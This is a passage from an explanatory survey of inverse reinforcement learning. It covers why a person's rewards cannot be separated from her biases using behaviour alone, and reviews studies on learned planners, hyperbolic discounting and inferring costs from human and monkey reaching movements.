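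If a person's reward could be anything, a machine acting for her can't protect her much by being careful. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues that every policy has some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. With two roads and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy has a lower limit.

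### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They find that Occam's razor doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs.

To see why, take the shortest program that outputs a planner and a reward that together fit the behaviour. Adding one instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, makes the program output the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the first pair, these are "ignore the reward and follow this policy" and "set the reward to zero". The shortest program for each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.

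Simplicity is also a poor guide to the sign of the reward. For every pair (p, R) there is also a pair (−p, −R), where the planner −p does with any reward what p would do with the opposite one. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs produce the same behaviour, and their programs have almost the same length. For example, an economist may describe a driver as maximising a reward while an engineer describes her as minimising a cost, in about as many words. Her behaviour doesn't show which of the two quantities is good for her, and a machine that got this wrong would pursue the opposite of what she wants.

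Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Limiting the complexity of only the reward, or only the planner, doesn't help either, because the first degenerate pair has the simplest possible reward and the other two have very simple planners.

The argument depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the program for the right pair is just "0" and the programs for all other pairs are extremely long. They restrict their result to languages in which the extra instructions are short, which they call reasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

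Even in such a language, a few extra instructions can make an explanation much less likely, because a standard simplicity prior halves its probability for every additional bit of program. An explanation that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair, but not that they are shorter than the right pair.

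Armstrong and Mindermann rely here on a conjecture that the right pair is much more complex. The policy already specifies what people do, while the right pair must also specify how much of it is a mistake. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair would have to quantify this bias for each product. People's judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and even within one person, so choosing a pair seems to require information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

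These arguments are reasonable, but a short rule for separating biases from preferences may still exist. One candidate treats apparent biases as the best use of a limited brain in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this rule would be extremely difficult to apply and that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they don't.

They conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as reasonable planning, and they can't come from observation alone. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree on when someone else is being irrational. The methods in earlier sections relied on such assumptions too. Maximum score, for example, assumes that the person chooses the better option more often than not.

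The same need arises when somebody has influenced the choice. If people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, they may like the product, or the advertisement may have interfered with their planning. Both explanations fit the sales figures, but the advertisement helped the buyers only if the first is true.

Evidence about the person's internal reasoning might help. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. She calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out that the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading it could see whether she had calculated from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the reader would need to know what each variable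 stands for, and nobody has that information for a human brain.

### Learning the planner

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of assuming a particular bias with a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. If the learner correctly models her as underestimating how long tasks take, it can infer that she wanted to finish on time. If it instead assumes that she overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that she enjoys writing late at night.

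Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the learner knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally.

Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward as input and returns a policy. Its layers imitate the repeated calculation of state values. The learner can adjust either the network or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the network reproduces the demonstrated policies.

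When some rewards are known, the learner trains the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then freezes it and infers the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. When none are known, it first trains the network to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies. It then uses the network to estimate the rewards behind 8,000 demonstrated policies, and finally adjusts the network and these estimates together.

The tasks were random gridworlds of 14 by 14 squares, with a reward or a penalty on seven squares in each. One of the six simulated demonstrators was optimal. Two were tempted by small rewards close by, one planned only a few steps ahead, one overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one underestimated this. Shah and colleagues also created a version of each demonstrator with Boltzmann noise. They then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much true reward this earned,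 as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages their results separately over the six demonstrators without noise and the six with it.

| Planner used by the learner | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
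| Learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Learned from a random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation, nearly optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. Knowing some rewards helped most when the demonstrators were both noisy and tempted by nearby rewards, where it raised the score to almost 99%.

The random start had no normative assumption, and the rewards learned from it were almost useless, yet it predicted behaviour better than any other method. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the near-optimal start. The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe therefore occurs in a practical algorithm. A planner-reward pair can predict a person well, even in new surroundings, and still contain a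 useless reward.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy far outweighs the benefit of learning the planner. With the optimal demonstrator, the exact calculation scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%. But this comparison leaves out the noisy demonstrators. The exact calculation scored below 10% for two of them, so the learned planners did better overall.

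The task may also have been easy for a learner that ignores biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, which is nearly all the information a planner needs. That would explain why the exact calculation scored at least 96% with four of the five biased demonstrators whose actions had no noise.

A real person would not supply 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. She may also have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Ghosal and colleagues needed only four known rewards for their calibration, but they estimated a single number.

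### Naming the biases

A learner needs much less data if it knows which biases to look for and only has to estimate their strength. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). Someone who discounts this way may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30, then change her mind on day 30 and take the 100 dollars.

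She may or may not foresee such changes. Suppose she prefers a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, but the shortest way to the café passes the shop. A naive person takes the shortest way and gives in when she smells the doughnuts, while a sophisticated person expects this and takes a longer route.

Evans and colleagues describe a person by her rewards, her beliefs about which places are open, her discounting strength k, her type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting) and the amount of Boltzmann noise. They assign equal prior probability to all values within certain limits, then use Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain an observed walk.

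If someone heads for the café and ends up in the doughnut shop, she is either very erratic or naive, meaning that she did not foresee the temptation. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set off for it, but not by enough to resist them. If she takes the long route, she may be avoiding temptation, or she may have been looking for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. The learner assigns a probability to each explanation.

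In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person eats doughnuts on two trips and takes the long route to the café on a third. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the third trip as noise. Their model, which includes hyperbolic discounting, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

They compared the model with human judges because an invented person has no real preferences to check it against. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. This is weak support, since a group of that size could easily split that way by chance. Their other experiments are more convincing. When 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café twice rated explanations for a single walk, they rated temptation highest. When 71 others wrote their own explanations, the three most common kinds were also the three that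 scored highest under the model.

Agreement with human judges suggests that the model has captured some of the normative assumptions people share, but it can't show that those assumptions are right. The model also accounts only for the biases on its list, so it would attribute the effects of any other bias to the walker's preferences or beliefs, or to noise.

### A gym membership

Knowing exactly how a person discounts future rewards isn't enough to identify her reward function. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a woman who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), which lets her exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefit (+30). Going home has a reward of 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two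 steps away counts a third as much.

Before she buys, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. If she is naive, she buys the membership and doesn't use it, but if she is sophisticated, she foresees this and doesn't buy. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute person, who sticks to her original plan and exercises. Under ordinary exponential discounting, which uses a constant factor γ, the three types behave identically.

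Skalse and Abate extend the Boltzmann model to all three types and work out what the model identifies for the naive and sophisticated types. One number per state remains undetermined, as in the result by Cao and colleagues.

Suppose the woman is naive and has Boltzmann noise with β = 1. She then buys a membership 73% of the time, and exercises 27% of the time once she has one. At least two very different rewards lead to this behaviour, even if we fix the value of going home at zero:

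| | She wants to be fit | She likes buying memberships |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for having exercised | 30 | 0 |
| Buys a membership | 73% | 73% |
| Exercises as a member | 27% | 27% |
| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

An adviser who wants to help her act in her long-term interest would give opposite advice in the two cases. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment where every task eventually ends, each reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to the next step, which is one half here. Even then, they show that the problem arises in some environments.

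As with the cyclist's misjudged discount factor, the free numbers cancel only if the planner using the reward applies the same discounting as the person who supplied the data. Outside information can remove the ambiguity. If the learner knew that buying a membership has a cost of exactly 1 unit for her, only the first column would fit.

Before she joins, the woman prefers exercising, but afterwards she prefers going home. No data can determine which preference the adviser should serve. Skalse and Abate point out that when preferences change like this, "the better policy" has no unambiguous meaning. Planning without discounting gives neither moment's preference priority. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it would still be needed even if her reward were known exactly.

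### Why a hand stops short

Human movement is a more favourable case because researchers have measured several of its sources of error. Some of this noise is signal-dependent, meaning that it grows with the strength of the movement or the stimulus. A learner that does not model this noise may wrongly attribute a person's caution to a dislike of effort.

A simplified reach shows how this mistake arises. A person reaches for a target D centimetres away by choosing a strength u, which moves her hand u centimetres on average. The actual distance varies with a standard deviation of cu. If she minimises the squared distance by which she misses, plus an effort cost of ru², her expected cost is

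(D − u)² + c²u² + ru²

and the best strength is u = D/(1 + c² + r). Her average reach therefore reveals only the sum of c² and r, so a noisy arm and a dislike of effort have the same effect on it.

Uncertain vision can also make a person stop short. If the targets usually lie near the starting point and the person can't see them clearly, a target that looks distant is probably closer than it looks, so the best guess is a little short of where it appears. The table compares three people, each with only one reason for stopping short. For the third, the targets are normally distributed around the starting point with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and her visual error has a standard deviation of 2.24 cm.

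| Reason for stopping short | Average reach to a target at 10 cm | Spread at 10 cm | Spread at 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of effort (r = 0.05) | 9.52 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Motor noise (c = 0.224) | 9.52 cm | 2.13 cm | 4.26 cm |
| Uncertain vision | 9.52 cm | 2.13 cm | 2.13 cm |

The three people have the same average at every distance, but their spreads differ. A learner that treated the second person's spread as noise of a fixed size would get the right average only by assuming r = 0.05, although effort adds nothing to her cost. Unknown recording errors could make people indistinguishable again. Someone who dislikes effort, recorded by a tracker with a random error of 2.13 cm, would produce exactly the same data as the person with uncertain vision. To distinguish them, the experimenter would need to test the tracker or watch how the person corrects her hand during the reach.

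### Two people drawing conclusions

Real reaches consist of many small corrections. In the model used by Schultheis and colleagues, the person doesn't know exactly where her hand is. At each step she updates an estimate of its state from what she sees and feels, then chooses a control signal in proportion to that estimate. The experimenter has to infer her cost function, usually from the recorded movement alone, without access to her sensations, estimates or control signals.

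This makes the likelihood hard to compute. The hand's present state isn't enough to predict its next one, because the next movement depends on where she believes her hand is, and all the earlier positions are evidence about that belief. The experimenter therefore keeps track of a probability distribution over her estimate. For each candidate cost function, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the best rule for updating her estimate and the best rule for choosing the control. With noise of a fixed size these are separate problems. With signal-dependent noise each rule affects the other, so Schultheis and colleagues use a method that Emanuel Todorov published in 2005, which improves them in turn.
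2. From the current distribution over her estimate, predict the next state of her hand and her next estimate together. The exact prediction isn't a normal distribution, because the signal-dependent noise multiplies one random quantity by another. Replace it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance.
3. Note how probable this prediction makes the state that actually followed, use that state to update the distribution over her estimate, and go back to the second step.

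Multiplying the probabilities gives an approximate likelihood, and a search finds the costs that make it largest.

Schultheis and colleagues tested this on simulated reaches with a single joint. They estimated three costs, which were for effort, for still moving at the end, and for still accelerating at the end. With 100 reaches at a time, the typical error in the logarithm of each cost was 0.027. The error rose to 1.766 when they left signal-dependent noise out of the learner's model, and to 0.702 when they replaced it with fixed noise of the right average size. If these are natural logarithms, the estimates were typically off by 3% with the full model and by a factor of about 2 with fixed noise.

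The only real recordings came from a rhesus monkey that reached for targets to earn a reward. Simulated reaches with the inferred costs looked much like the monkey's. This supports the model as a description of the monkey's movements but doesn't show that the inferred costs are right, since nobody knows the true ones. The method also requires linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and in these tests the learner was given the size of every noise source.

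### Seeking light, or liking it

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) relaxes several of these restrictions. Its method handles non-linear movements, such as those of an arm with two joints, and estimates the sizes of the motor and perceptual noise together with the costs. It approximates the movement by a linear model around each recorded path, so the learner also avoids solving the person's planning problem again for every candidate set of costs and noise sizes. The method also allows for randomness in the person's decisions, as in the maximum-entropy model, alongside the noise in her senses and muscles.

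They tested the method on four simulated tasks with four unknowns each: the cost of effort, the cost of moving at the end, the motor noise and the perceptual noise. For each task, they drew 100 sets of values and simulated 50 movements per set. They compared the method with a maximum-entropy model that left out the person's uncertainty about the state. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true value.

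| Task | Straub and colleagues | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

The data for all four tasks are simulated, although Straub and colleagues describe the first two as human behavioural tasks. The simulated people also planned as the method assumes. The results therefore show that these four numbers can be recovered together when the model is right, but they provide little evidence about people who plan differently.

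In a fifth task, what a person wants can be confused with what she can see. She has to reach a target in a room with a lamp, and her sense of position gets worse in proportion to her distance from the lamp. The sensible plan is to walk towards the lamp first, even though this leads away from the target, and head for the target once she knows where she is. Someone who simply likes being near the lamp might take a similar path.

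Straub and colleagues simulated 100 walks by a person who didn't care about the light but saw poorly in the dark. Their method correctly inferred that she had almost no liking for light, and it estimated her perceptual uncertainty close to the true value. The maximum-entropy method found the right target but attributed the detour to her wanting to be in that part of the room. A robot relying on this conclusion might leave a lamp on for someone who only needed to find her way.

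The two explanations can be separated here because the model specifies how position errors grow with distance from the lamp, and these errors affect the scatter of the paths as well as their average direction. The separation could fail if the real errors followed another pattern. Straub and colleagues also warn that the approximations are likely to be inaccurate when a person's beliefs are far from normally distributed, for example when she thinks she is in one of two distant places, and that adding more unknowns will make some of them impossible to tell apart. With a real person, the explanations could be tested directly by adding a handrail that lets her feel where she is. She would then stop making the detour if she used the lamp only to see, but would still have a reason to make it if she liked the light.
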